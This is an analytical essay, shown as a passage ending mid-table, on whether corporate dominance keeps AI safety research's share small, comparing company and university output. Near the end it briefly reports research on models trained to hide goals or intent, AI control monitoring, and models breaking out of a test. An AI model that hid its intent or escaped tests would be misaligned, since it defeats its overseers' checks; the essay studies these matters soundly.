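Companies write too few papers for their neglect of safety to explain its low share of AI research. Suppose they write 11.5% of AI papers, as Stanford HAI estimates for computer science, and that safety makes up 3% of papers both inside and outside companies. If companies stopped publishing safety research, the overall share would fall only from 3% to about 2.7%. To raise the overall share to 10% by themselves, they would have to devote 64% of their papers to safety.

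Companies' own choices could matter more at the leading conferences. If companies wrote 38% of the papers there and safety made up 8.3% of every group's papers, dropping all their safety research would reduce the overall share from 8.3% to 5.1%. They could directly reduce it little further, because the 38% includes every paper with even one company author. Across AI research as a whole, corporate dominance can keep the safety share low only by changing what other people study.

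### How influence could lower the safety share

Companies dominate AI research partly by controlling access to models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. They offered 45 of the models through an interface that lets outsiders send requests and receive answers but not see inside the model. A university researcher can use such an interface to test how a model behaves, but usually not to study its internal workings or repeat its training. Researchers can rarely build a substitute. Thompson's team notes that some useful abilities appear only in large models, and that faults such as toxic language and stereotyping seem to grow with size.

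However, a shortage of computing power could also raise the safety share. Researchers who can't afford to train a leading model have less reason to try to build a better one, and may turn to cheaper questions, including safety. Companies also share some of their models. The second most common kind of release in 2025 let anyone download a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) and modify them freely. These releases let universities study models they couldn't have built.

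Companies may also influence research through students' career plans. Most new AI PhDs now go to companies, and a student who expects to do so has a reason to choose a thesis topic that companies hire for. If companies want people who can make models faster and cheaper, students will learn to do that, including those who later stay at a university. But the same pressure favours safety once companies start hiring safety researchers in large numbers. The hiring figures also don't show what graduates would have studied without this pressure.

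The maximum direct effect of grants is easier to estimate. Suppose that company money paid for no safety research, and that its recipients would otherwise have done as much safety research as everyone else. With 10% of papers funded by companies, a safety share of 3% would fall to 2.7%. For the effect to be larger, company money would have to influence people who don't receive it, such as a professor who avoids criticising a company that might fund the next project.

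Many researchers who write about the effects of AI on society have financial ties to large technology companies. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a 2021 study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that 59% of papers on ethical and social questions in leading journals had at least one author with such ties. This figure doesn't show that the ties changed what anyone wrote. Google put clearer pressure on its own staff when it opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models. The dispute led to the departure of two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

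Companies influence AI research most broadly through imitation. Researchers build on tools and methods that others already use, and many of these come from companies. Google researchers introduced the transformer, and Meta created PyTorch, a software library used throughout AI research. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu that explains why too many researchers may choose the dominant technology. Those who improve it benefit immediately from everyone's interest in it, while those who keep an alternative alive help the whole field if the dominant technology later disappoints, but receive little of that benefit themselves.

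The main ideas of deep learning were decades old when graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games, made it practical in the 2010s. Its success then attracted investment in more data and better hardware, which made deep learning even more attractive.

Imitating companies doesn't necessarily draw other researchers away from safety, however. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. If other researchers follow these companies, they will take up safety as well as capabilities research.

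### Has AI research become narrower?

If companies pull the whole field towards their own interests, AI research should become less varied. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in 1.84 million arXiv papers posted up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers and described each abstract as a mixture of several hundred topics, using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They measured diversity by how evenly research was spread over the topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two.

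The first and third measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. The second rose earlier and more smoothly. The evidence therefore mostly shows that the field stopped becoming more varied, with only slight signs of a decline in diversity.

Company research was narrower than other AI research. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, advertising, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning, while universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics. But companies did relatively more research on adversarial attacks, a safety topic, so a narrower range of research doesn't necessarily mean less safety research.

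The difference is less clear when Klinger and colleagues compare individual organisations. They studied 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each. After adjusting for the number of papers, they found a statistically significant gap between companies and other organisations in only two of nine basic versions of the comparison. Some elite universities, including Stanford and MIT, were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies and may have adopted their interests, or the companies may have chosen to work with them because the universities already shared those interests.

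Company funding is also weakly associated with narrower research. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 77% of the references in company-funded papers were to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. Stanford HAI reported that AI research in 2024 was still concentrated in a few core topics but that its range had continued to expand.

Stagnation in the diversity of AI research didn't prevent safety research from growing. Safety's share of AI research nearly doubled from 2017 to 2022 in the reconstruction from ETO's figures, while the main diversity measures were flat or had few data. Safety is a small part of the field, so it can grow quickly without much effect on measures of overall diversity.

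### Causes and correlations

*The De-democratization of AI* concluded that the sudden rise of deep learning in 2012 increased the presence of large companies and elite universities at AI conferences. It used other computer science conferences to estimate what would have happened without that rise. This causal evidence supports the explanation based on computing power, but it doesn't measure how much AI research is about safety.

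Evidence that company papers change other people's behaviour is weaker. Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Publishing to Coordinate*, studied large American companies from 2014 to 2019, when their yearly output of AI papers grew from 2,592 to 6,609. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) in a company's AI publishing was associated with its suppliers employing 7.1% more people with AI skills the following year. Jiao and colleagues propose that papers reassure suppliers that the company is committed to AI, which makes it worthwhile for them to invest in AI too.

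They compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies. They also found no similar link for the companies' customers, business partners or competitors, which makes a general AI boom a less likely explanation. But they acknowledge having no natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changed some companies' publishing and left others' alone. For example, a company's plan to use more AI might lead it both to publish papers and to ask its suppliers to prepare. A supplier hiring AI staff also differs greatly from a professor choosing a research topic. If anything, the lack of an effect on competitors is a reason to doubt that company papers influence everyone who can read them.

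| Proposed link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Deep learning increased companies' presence in AI research | Causal estimate, using other conferences for comparison |
| Company papers lead suppliers to adopt AI | Correlation over time, with some other explanations ruled out |
| Company authorship or funding brings more citations | Correlation, partly adjusted for topic in the case of authorship |
| Company involvement makes AI research narrower | Correlation |
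| Company influence lowers safety's share of AI research | No direct test |

Klinger and colleagues describe their work as descriptive and suggest testing the mechanism by following researchers who start working with companies, or move to one, to see whether their topics change. For safety, the test would also need to compare them with similar researchers who made no such move, because people already losing interest in safety might be more likely to take a job on a commercial product.

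By 2021, companies were already building nearly all of the largest models. Safety's share of research at the leading machine-learning conferences then rose from 0.7% that year to 8.3% in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument, that corporate dominance keeps the share small. The share might have risen faster if universities had controlled the field. But much of the recent safety research is about language models that companies built, and without those models safety researchers would have had less to study.

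## How much safety research companies do compared with universities

If the profit motive holds back safety research, companies should devote a smaller share of their research to it than universities, which have no AI product to sell. The two main comparisons give opposite results. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies do proportionally less responsible AI research than universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that five leading AI companies do proportionally more safety research than six leading universities.

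### A survey of 1,771 companies

Ahmed and colleagues listed every company with at least one American patent in a class that covers AI methods, which gave 1,771 companies. They then collected peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 by these companies and by 100 American universities that lead in computer science. The companies had 679,919 papers and the universities 5,265,419. These papers covered all subjects, so the team next identified the conventional and responsible AI papers among them.

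Their main method combined two classifiers. One scored a paper by its abstract and counted for 70% of the total. The other scored it by its title and the name of the journal or conference, and counted for 30%. A paper qualified if its total was more than 0.5. For example, a paper that scored 0.6 on the first classifier and 0.2 on the second would total 0.48 and would not qualify.

The classifiers were trained on 7,355 papers, including 930 examples of responsible AI, mostly from three specialist conferences (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Ahmed and colleagues checked 500 results by hand and found that 92.4% were right. But responsible AI papers are rare, so a classifier that never found one could also be right most of the time.

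The researchers repeated the analysis twice, once with a keyword list from experts and once with a language model given a few dozen labelled examples. All three methods showed companies doing proportionally less responsible AI research than universities.

### Do 90% of AI companies do none?

Only 519 of the 1,771 companies had published any AI research. About 179 of those (34.5%) had published at least one paper on responsible AI. That is 10.1% of all the companies, which fits the best-known claim from the study's first version, that about 90% of companies with AI patents do no responsible AI research.

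In a 2024 summary of that version, Ahmed also gave lower figures for "meaningful engagement", 3.3% of the 1,771 companies and 11.2% of the 519, which both come to about 58 companies. The summary doesn't define the term, but the revised study singles out companies with five or more responsible AI papers, which may be the same group.

The 90% figure is weak evidence that companies neglect responsible AI in particular. About 1,592 companies published nothing on it, but 1,252 of these (79%) published no AI research of any kind. This group includes, for example, a manufacturer that patents a way to spot faults on a production line but never publishes a paper.

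Many of the other 340 companies may have published too few AI papers to be likely to have one on responsible AI. Suppose that each AI paper a company writes has a 2.5% chance of being about responsible AI, which is the reference rate in Ahmed and colleagues' charts. A company with ten AI papers would then have a 78% chance of having none on responsible AI, and it would need 28 to have a better than even chance of at least one. Most of the companies publish little. The 100 with the most AI papers account for 74% of the whole collection, and the rest average about eight papers a year each on all subjects combined.

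### The 100 leading companies

A fairer test compares the 100 companies and 100 universities that publish the most AI research. Ahmed and colleagues plotted each organisation's responsible AI papers against its conventional AI papers, then fitted one line to the companies and another to the universities. The companies' line was flatter, meaning that each additional conventional paper went with fewer additional responsible AI papers among companies than among universities. Ahmed and colleagues found the same when they weighted papers by citations, adjusted for each paper's age.

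The main exceptions are IBM, Google and Microsoft, the three companies with the most AI papers. They publish responsible AI research at rates similar to elite universities. The low rate for companies must therefore come mainly from the other 97, which include carmakers, phone companies, arms manufacturers, and oil companies such as Exxon Mobil and Halliburton. The list also includes Sandia National Laboratories and a hospital group, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

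The study may also overstate how much responsible AI research universities do. Universities employ many economists, lawyers and philosophers, and the classifier seems to have counted some of their work on other subjects as responsible AI research. Ahmed and colleagues grouped the responsible AI papers by vocabulary and named one group "equitable AI". Its most typical words were "poverty", "inequality" and "income", and none of its top 15 words referred to AI or algorithms.

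The gap between companies and universities was also wider in journals than at conferences, which fits this suspicion because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences while economists rely on journals. But a gap also appeared when a language model classified the papers separately, so errors of this kind probably don't explain all of it.

### Company authors at conferences

Ahmed and colleagues also found that between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 29% to 37% at ten leading AI conferences but stayed between 20% and 23% at the three responsible AI conferences. Counting authors fractionally gave the same pattern.

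These percentages can be turned into a rough comparison of rates. At the end of the period, the ten AI conferences had 37 company papers for every 63 others, and the responsible AI conferences had about 22 for every 78. Relative to their conventional AI research, companies therefore presented about half as much responsible AI research as everyone else:

(22/78) / (37/63) ≈ 0.48

The same calculation for 2018, with 29% in place of 37%, gives about 0.69. The ratio then fell because companies' share of conventional research grew while their share of the responsible AI conferences stayed the same. Their output at those conferences therefore kept pace with everyone else's.

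Ahmed and colleagues checked whether companies had been presenting their responsible AI research at the larger conferences instead. They found 1,311 responsible AI papers at the ten AI conferences from 2010 to 2022, and the companies' share of these had also stayed roughly level in recent years.

They also counted more than 250 companies with papers at each of the ten AI conferences, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO. This comparison is less informative because the ten AI conferences together published about 75 times as many papers as the three specialist ones.

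The responsible AI papers that companies do write are cited often. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three specialist conferences had a company author, more than twice the share among all papers at these conferences. Six of the 50 had only company authors. Google was involved in ten and Microsoft in nine.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers five companies (Anthropic, Google including DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The researchers searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They added research from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAlex misses much of it. They left out product promotions and system cards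 (company documents about a model's abilities and risks).

They then looked for papers on safety and reliability, which they define as research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or makes models safer or more reliable, before or after release. They cut the 9,439 papers by about half with a keyword search, then used a language model to narrow the rest to 1,178. The table uses fractional authorship.

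| | Safety and reliability papers | Other generative AI papers | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 255 | 1,272 | 1,527 | 16.7% |
| Six universities | 438 | 3,140 | 3,578 | 12.2% |
| Together | 693 | 4,412 | 5,105 | 13.6% |

The paper gives the shares as 16% for companies and 12% for universities. It describes the 1,272 and 3,140 papers as "all generative AI" papers, but its totals are correct only if these figures leave out the safety papers. Dividing the number of safety papers by these figures gives 20% and 14%, which are too high. Without fractional authorship, the shares are 15.1% and 11.5%, so the companies' lead doesn't depend on how joint papers are divided.

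The companies' lead could, however, come entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for only 126 of the 1,527 company papers. If 84 of those 126 were about safety, the share of safety papers at Google, Microsoft and Meta combined would be 12.2%, the same as at the universities.

The definition of safety also favours companies. It includes work that makes models "functional, helpful, and harmless" and tests of how well models perform. Training with human feedback counts as safety research, although companies have an obvious commercial reason to do it. A narrower definition would exclude some of this work and might shrink or eliminate companies' lead.

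Secrecy could also explain why safety makes up a larger share of companies' papers than of universities'. Companies have about 20 safety papers for every 100 others, and universities about 14. Suppose universities are equally likely to publish both kinds of research. If companies were 1.44 times as likely to publish a safety result as any other, they would be doing no more safety research than universities, relative to their other work. For example, they might publish 72% of their safety research and 50% of the rest. Companies have stronger reasons to hide capabilities research than safety research, so a difference of this size is quite plausible.

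### Why the two studies disagree

| | Ahmed and colleagues | *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,771 with AI patents, and the 100 with the most AI papers | Five leading AI companies |
| Universities | 100 in the United States | Six in the United States |
| Years | 2010–2022 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Research counted | Responsible AI | Safety and reliability |
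| Compared with | Conventional AI research | All generative AI research |
| Sources | Peer-reviewed papers | Papers, preprints and two company websites |
| Result | Lower rate at companies | Higher rate at companies |

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their choice of companies. Ahmed and colleagues find low rates mostly among companies that *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* leaves out. Google and Microsoft, which wrote 88% of the company papers in that study, are two of the three exceptions that Ahmed and colleagues name. The studies therefore conflict much less about these two companies than their headline results suggest.

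The results also depend on how each study defines safety research. Ahmed and colleagues trained their classifier on conferences about fairness, accountability and ethics, which universities study more than companies do. A company with many papers on keeping language models under control and few on discrimination would score low in their study and high in the other.

The years covered may make the difference larger. Ahmed and colleagues' data end in 2022, before most of the recent growth in safety research. Silva and Oduro's conference counts cover that growth but don't separate companies from universities, so they can't show whether companies caught up as the field grew or were already ahead.

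Counting only peer-reviewed papers also excludes work that OpenAI and Anthropic publish only on their own websites. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their study may miss some of what companies do, including research they never publish.

Neither study varies these factors separately, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. The Emerging Technology Observatory's Almanac allows a partial check because it applies the same broad definition of safety to every organisation. Dividing the number of safety articles from each company by the number of all its AI articles for 2019 to 2024 gives the following shares.

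| Company | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| Tencent | 162 | 3,410 | 4.8% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% |

All five companies are above the worldwide share of about 3%, and the three American ones are at more than twice that. IBM and Microsoft again have high shares. The comparison favors the companies, because the worldwide figure includes a lot of applied research in hospitals and factories, and leading universities may also be well above it. But these five companies, at least, do not lower the worldwide share.

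The evidence doesn't support a general rule that companies do proportionally less safety research than universities. Most companies that use AI publish little or nothing on responsible AI, but the companies that publish the most research do proportionally about as much of this work as universities, or more, at least in public. These large publishers matter more to the question of what holds back research on frontier systems, because they include companies that build those systems.

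### Counting the output of three laboratories

A more direct approach is to go through everything a company publishes, as Finke did for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). The count covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety research changed over time.

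The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke was surprised by the fall and suggests that Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while publishing more about its products.

The count is too crude to show which company does the most safety research. Titles are a poor guide to content. For example, "Putting up Bumpers" is a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, but its title doesn't mention safety. The count also missed that blog. After Finke posted the results on LessWrong, one commenter listed 15 items that had appeared only on the blog. If 34 of the 86 Anthropic posts counted were about safety (40%), adding those 15 would raise the share to 49%. Several of the missing posts are recent, so they could account for part of the apparent decline.

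Comparisons between the companies are even harder. Google DeepMind's list includes its work on scientific problems, which it can publish without helping rivals build better language models. Including this work lowers its safety share regardless of how much safety research it does. OpenAI appears to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts on its blog. A short post also counts the same as a year-long project, as Finke acknowledges.

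Another commenter argued that public data can't answer the question, because what matters is safety's share of work on frontier language models, and companies publish little of their capabilities research. This is a serious objection to using public data to learn how companies divide their researchers' time, but the data can still help explain safety's share of published papers.

### What companies' own papers do to the total

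The weighted-average formula for the overall safety share applies here too, with universities standing in for everyone else and *w* for the fraction of papers that companies write. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, *w* is 1,527 out of 5,105, or about 30%. With the paper's rounded shares of 16% and 12%, the total is

0.3 × 16% + 0.7 × 12% = 13.2%

(The unrounded figures give 13.6%.) If companies had devoted the same share of their papers to safety as universities did, the total safety share would have been 12%. On this evidence, the companies' papers raise the safety share by 1.2 percentage points.

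But the true company share could be lower if the definition is too generous or the five companies are unusual. The next table keeps the university share at 12% and shows several possible company shares. Of these company shares, only the 16% comes from the data. The 6% is an illustration based on the conference figures from Ahmed and colleagues, which suggest that companies do about half as much responsible AI research as others.

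| Company share | Total if *w* = 22% | Total if *w* = 30% | Total if *w* = 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12.9% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| 12% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 6% | 10.7% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 0% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The three values of *w* measure companies' part in the field in different ways. The 30% comes from comparing five companies with only six universities, and adding more universities would reduce it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers a much wider group of institutions and attributes 1,425 of 6,515 foundation model papers (22%) to companies. At the ten leading AI conferences, 37% of papers had at least one company author, so this figure overestimates the share that companies write themselves.

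Whichever value is right, the effect is modest. With *w* at 30%, companies that did half as much safety research as universities would lower the total from 12% to 10.2%. Even if they published none, it would still be 8.4%. The general rule is that the total equals the university share multiplied by

1 − *w*(1 − *r*)

where *r* is the company share divided by the university share. Since *r* can't be less than zero, companies' own neglect can never reduce the total by more than the fraction *w*. In AI research as a whole, where companies write a much smaller part of the papers, the effect is smaller still.

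Companies' share of published research may also be shrinking. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with a company author at five AI conferences peaked in 2018–2021 and was lower by 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also found signs that several of the companies and universities it covered published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. If *w* is falling, companies' publishing choices affect the total less each year.

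Counting safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences provides a check that doesn't require an assumption about *w*. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found Google DeepMind authors on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. Together, these are at most 232 papers, or 10% of the safety papers. Without them, safety's share of all papers at these conferences over the whole period would be 3.8% instead of 4.2%. The three companies led only some of these papers. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107, and on the rest its researchers mostly joined projects that others ran.

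These companies also did not produce most of the recent growth. The researchers checked the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the three companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, so about 85% of the increase came from papers for which the researchers found no link. Some of those papers' authors may work at companies missing from the list, and the researchers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but neither problem is likely to reverse the result.

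### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the university share as fixed, although companies may influence it through jobs, grants and example. Even a modest influence could matter more than companies' own papers. With *w* at 30%, a one-point change in the university share moves the total by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the same change in the company share. If companies' influence had lowered the university share from 15% to 12%, the total would have fallen by 2.1 points, which is more than the 1.8 points it would lose if companies halved their own share from 12% to 6%.

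Using the formula to assign responsibility can also give the wrong answer when companies hire university researchers. Suppose companies hired the researchers who wrote 100 of the universities' 438 safety papers and put them on work they couldn't publish. The university share would fall from 12.2% to 9.7%, and the total from 13.6% to 11.8%, while the company share would stay at 16.7%. The formula would attribute the whole decline to universities, even though companies had caused it.

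Finally, the formula counts every paper equally. A company might use thousands of chips to test whether a new training method makes a frontier model more honest, while a university group writes three safety papers on small models in the same time. The university group would contribute three times as much to the safety share, regardless of the value of the results.

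## Which safety questions companies study and which they leave out

A company can devote as large a share of its research to safety as a university does and still avoid some questions altogether. If companies choose topics for profit, most of their safety papers should be about improving products or satisfying regulators, and few about harm to outsiders. Company papers do tend to follow this pattern, but universities neglect some of the same questions.

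### Topics in responsible AI research

Ahmed and colleagues compared the subjects of 10,799 responsible AI papers from 2010 to 2022, 391 with only company authors and 10,408 with only university authors. They left out joint papers, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart but also removes a lot of company research, because companies often publish with universities.

Software sorted the abstracts into ten groups by vocabulary, and the researchers named each group after its typical words. Company papers concentrated on bias, explainable AI, algorithmic fairness, and how people interact with AI. University papers also covered bias but focused more on ethics, inequality, and the human side of technology design. Papers from both covered privacy and data governance.

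Two other methods gave similar results. A topic model linked company authors with model performance, and university authors with accountability and effects on society. In a word count, company abstracts mentioned explainability more often than university abstracts did, and mentioned human rights, the environment and social benefits less often. Words about security, safety and preventing harm were about equally common in both. This is the comparison most relevant to AI safety, and it shows no sign that companies neglect the subject.

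Most of the other differences are consistent with a profit motive. Customers and regulators may want an explainable model, while a paper on human rights is unlikely to improve a product. Companies and universities covered much the same topics overall at the ten leading AI conferences, so the differences seem specific to responsible AI.

But part of the difference probably comes from social science papers that the classifier seems to have counted as responsible AI. For example, the typical words of the "accountability" topic include "police", "crime" and "racial". The word lists are also too broad. The environmental list includes every word that begins with "environ", so it would match a paper about a robot's working environment.

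Companies' range has widened over time. At the three specialist conferences on responsible AI, company papers covered four topics in 2018 and seven in 2022, while university papers went from eight to ten. (One passage in the study describes company research as becoming more concentrated, but the yearly topic counts point the other way.)

These topic counts depend heavily on the number of papers. The three conferences published 851 papers in five years, of which 802 had a university author and 160 had a company author. At least 111 papers therefore had both, so companies alone wrote at most 49, or about ten a year. Five papers drawn at random from eight equally common topics would cover about four of them on average. So companies might have covered half as many topics as universities in 2018 because they wrote so few papers.

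Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies usually took up a topic after universities had introduced it. With so few company papers, some of this delay could be chance. Still, one would expect the opposite order if companies were setting the agenda for responsible AI research.

### Do patents use responsible AI research?

Patents cite earlier work related to the invention, including research papers, so if companies build responsible AI research into their products, their patents should cite it. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with a database of 32.7 million citations from US patents to scientific papers. The table shows how many papers from 2010 to 2022 had at least one such citation.

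| Papers that patents cited | Responsible AI | Conventional AI | Not about AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With company authors | 88 | 7,532 | 26,970 | 34,590 |
| With university authors | 396 | 15,236 | 140,508 | 156,140 |

Patents cited 86 conventional AI papers from companies for every responsible AI paper. That sounds like neglect, but companies also write far fewer responsible AI papers, so there are fewer to cite. A fair test compares the chance that a patent will cite a paper of each kind. If companies wrote *R* responsible AI papers and *C* conventional ones, the ratio of the two chances is

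(88 / *R*) / (7,532 / *C*) = 0.0117 / (*R* / *C*)

Whether patents are more likely to cite a responsible AI paper or a conventional one depends on how many of each companies write. If companies write 2.5 responsible AI papers for every 100 conventional ones, the study's reference rate, a responsible AI paper is about half as likely to be cited (a ratio of 0.47). At 1.2 per 100, both kinds are equally likely to be cited, and at 0.5 per 100, a responsible AI paper is more than twice as likely to be cited. Most of the leading companies fall below 2.5 per 100.

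Comparing responsible AI papers with company papers of all kinds doesn't settle the matter either, because the number of responsible AI papers companies wrote is uncertain. Patents cited 5.1% of all company papers (34,590 of 683,390). They cited 88 company papers on responsible AI, which is above that rate if companies wrote fewer than about 1,740 such papers and below it if they wrote more. Company researchers wrote 391 without outside co-authors, so the total with joint papers must be higher. A broad keyword search found 3,311 papers with a company author, and the specialist conferences had 160. If all 3,471 were separate papers on responsible AI, patents cited 2.5% of them, half the usual rate.

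Responsible AI is also at a disadvantage in patent citations because the field is young and research takes years to reach patents. This problem most affects the study's separate test of AI patents. Those patents cited three responsible AI papers from companies and 1,438 conventional ones, but the patent data end in 2018, the first year for which the study has papers from the specialist conferences.

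Companies can also use research without patenting anything, and such uses wouldn't show up in a count of patent citations. For example, IBM released a free toolkit, AI Fairness 360, with more than 70 measures of fairness and methods for reducing bias, and Salesforce set up an office for the ethical use of its technology.

IBM, Microsoft and Google hold the most patents that cite responsible AI research, and they are also among the companies that publish such research at rates similar to those of elite universities. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that doing research helps a company use research done by others. That may be right, but companies with many AI patents would probably top this list even if they didn't publish such research.

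The patent data show that responsible AI research makes up a very small part of the research behind patents, but this would be true even if companies used every paper they could. The data therefore can't establish that responsible AI research is less commercially useful than other AI research.

### Eighty safety papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems less likely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They put each paper in the one category that suited it best.

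Research on human feedback made up 39% of the papers. This category includes the training methods behind today's chatbots and more speculative ideas, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Together with robustness and safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies), these two categories account for 69 of the 80 papers.

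Several of the smaller categories need explaining:

- **Safety by design** looks for alternatives to current methods that might allow proof that a system is safe.
- **Unlearning** removes dangerous knowledge from a model.
- **Model organisms** are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it, much as biologists study disease in mice.
- **Multi-agent safety** deals with what happens when AI systems interact.
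- **Control** aims to stop a model from doing harm even if it wants something its developer doesn't.

For each category, the researchers also assessed whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful. The table summarizes their assessments.

| Category | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer illegal answers | Large gain |
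| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Mainly helps hiring | Could help or backfire | Indirect, perhaps large |
| Robustness | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures | Needed for high-risk uses | Opens new markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports safety claims | Increasingly required | Some useful lessons |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Small for now | Little, apart from liability | May reduce it |
| Honesty | 3 | More trust | Rules unlikely soon | Large gain |
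| Safety by design | 2 | Little | None yet | Little for now |
| Unlearning | 2 | Fewer leaks | Helps with privacy law | Little |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little, could backfire | Could invite rules or lawsuits | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Weak, as blame is unclear | Weak, as blame is unclear | Growing |
| Control | 0 | Mainly among experts | None known | Allows wider use |

What companies publish mostly supports the profit explanation. They published most on human feedback, where all the incentives are favourable, and hardly anything on model organisms, where a company might fund research that produces evidence against itself.

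Honesty is an exception, because companies published only three papers on it even though customers would pay for a model that didn't make things up. Delaney and colleagues think that companies might keep such work to themselves, and that some of it is still too theoretical to attract them. Interpretability is the second-largest category, even though most customers would never notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

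Incentives may also match the papers less closely than they appear to. The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so knowing that a topic was popular could have made them more likely to see its benefits. The study also included no universities, so it cannot show whether companies are unusually narrow. University researchers might also prefer human feedback to safety by design, because human feedback gives results sooner.

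The counts for the smallest categories depend heavily on the search method. The first version of Delaney and colleagues' study included only 61 papers because an error in their code excluded some relevant ones. Even the corrected search missed Google DeepMind's work on Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, partly because the title contained none of the search terms. The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety therefore doesn't mean that the companies did no work on it.

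A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* was meant to include safety researchers' scores for each company's papers, but the plan was dropped, mainly because it would be hard to find people to do the scoring.

### How the forecast has held up

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would continue to get little attention from companies. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

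The forecast that companies would find model organisms research unattractive looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and then had other teams try to discover it. The forecast allowed for an exception here, because Anthropic had pioneered the approach. OpenAI's 2025 finding that training can lead a model to hide its intent came from closely related work.

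The forecast about multi-agent safety was right at first. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* describes research on the safety of AI agents as notably absent from company papers up to March 2025, although companies were already building agents. That category includes both single agents and groups, so the gap was even wider than the forecast implied. The gap may not last, because a company that sells agents loses money when they fail to work together. According to the incentive analysis, multi-agent safety research would also become more useful as agents spread.

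The same study has no category for safety by design, so it can't test that prediction. Governments can also fund such work. The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

A reader of *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum post about the study, pointed out that control had no papers and weak incentives, just like the topics in the pessimistic group. The researchers had expected more work on control if outsiders could show that it was promising, because it didn't conflict with companies' interests. By August 2026 OpenAI was spending heavily on a form of control, a system that monitors its own models for suspicious behaviour. The incentive had changed because the models had become more dangerous, and one group of them had already broken out of a test.

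Companies can quickly start studying a neglected safety topic once it matters for their own operations. A list of neglected topics is therefore a poor guide to what companies will study a few years later, even if profit drives their choices.

### Research on AI in everyday use

Laboratory tests can miss harms that appear only after release, when millions of people use a model in ways its developer didn't foresee. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* distinguishes between pre-deployment research, which studies a model before release, and post-deployment research, which studies its effects in real use. It reports that company safety research concentrates on alignment and testing, most of it pre-deployment, while universities focus much more on ethics and bias than companies do.

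They also searched for papers on high-risk uses and problems, with keywords such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasive". About 67 company papers and 217 university papers matched, which is 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The table gives the results by area, with percentages of the same totals.

| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
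|---|---|---|---|---|
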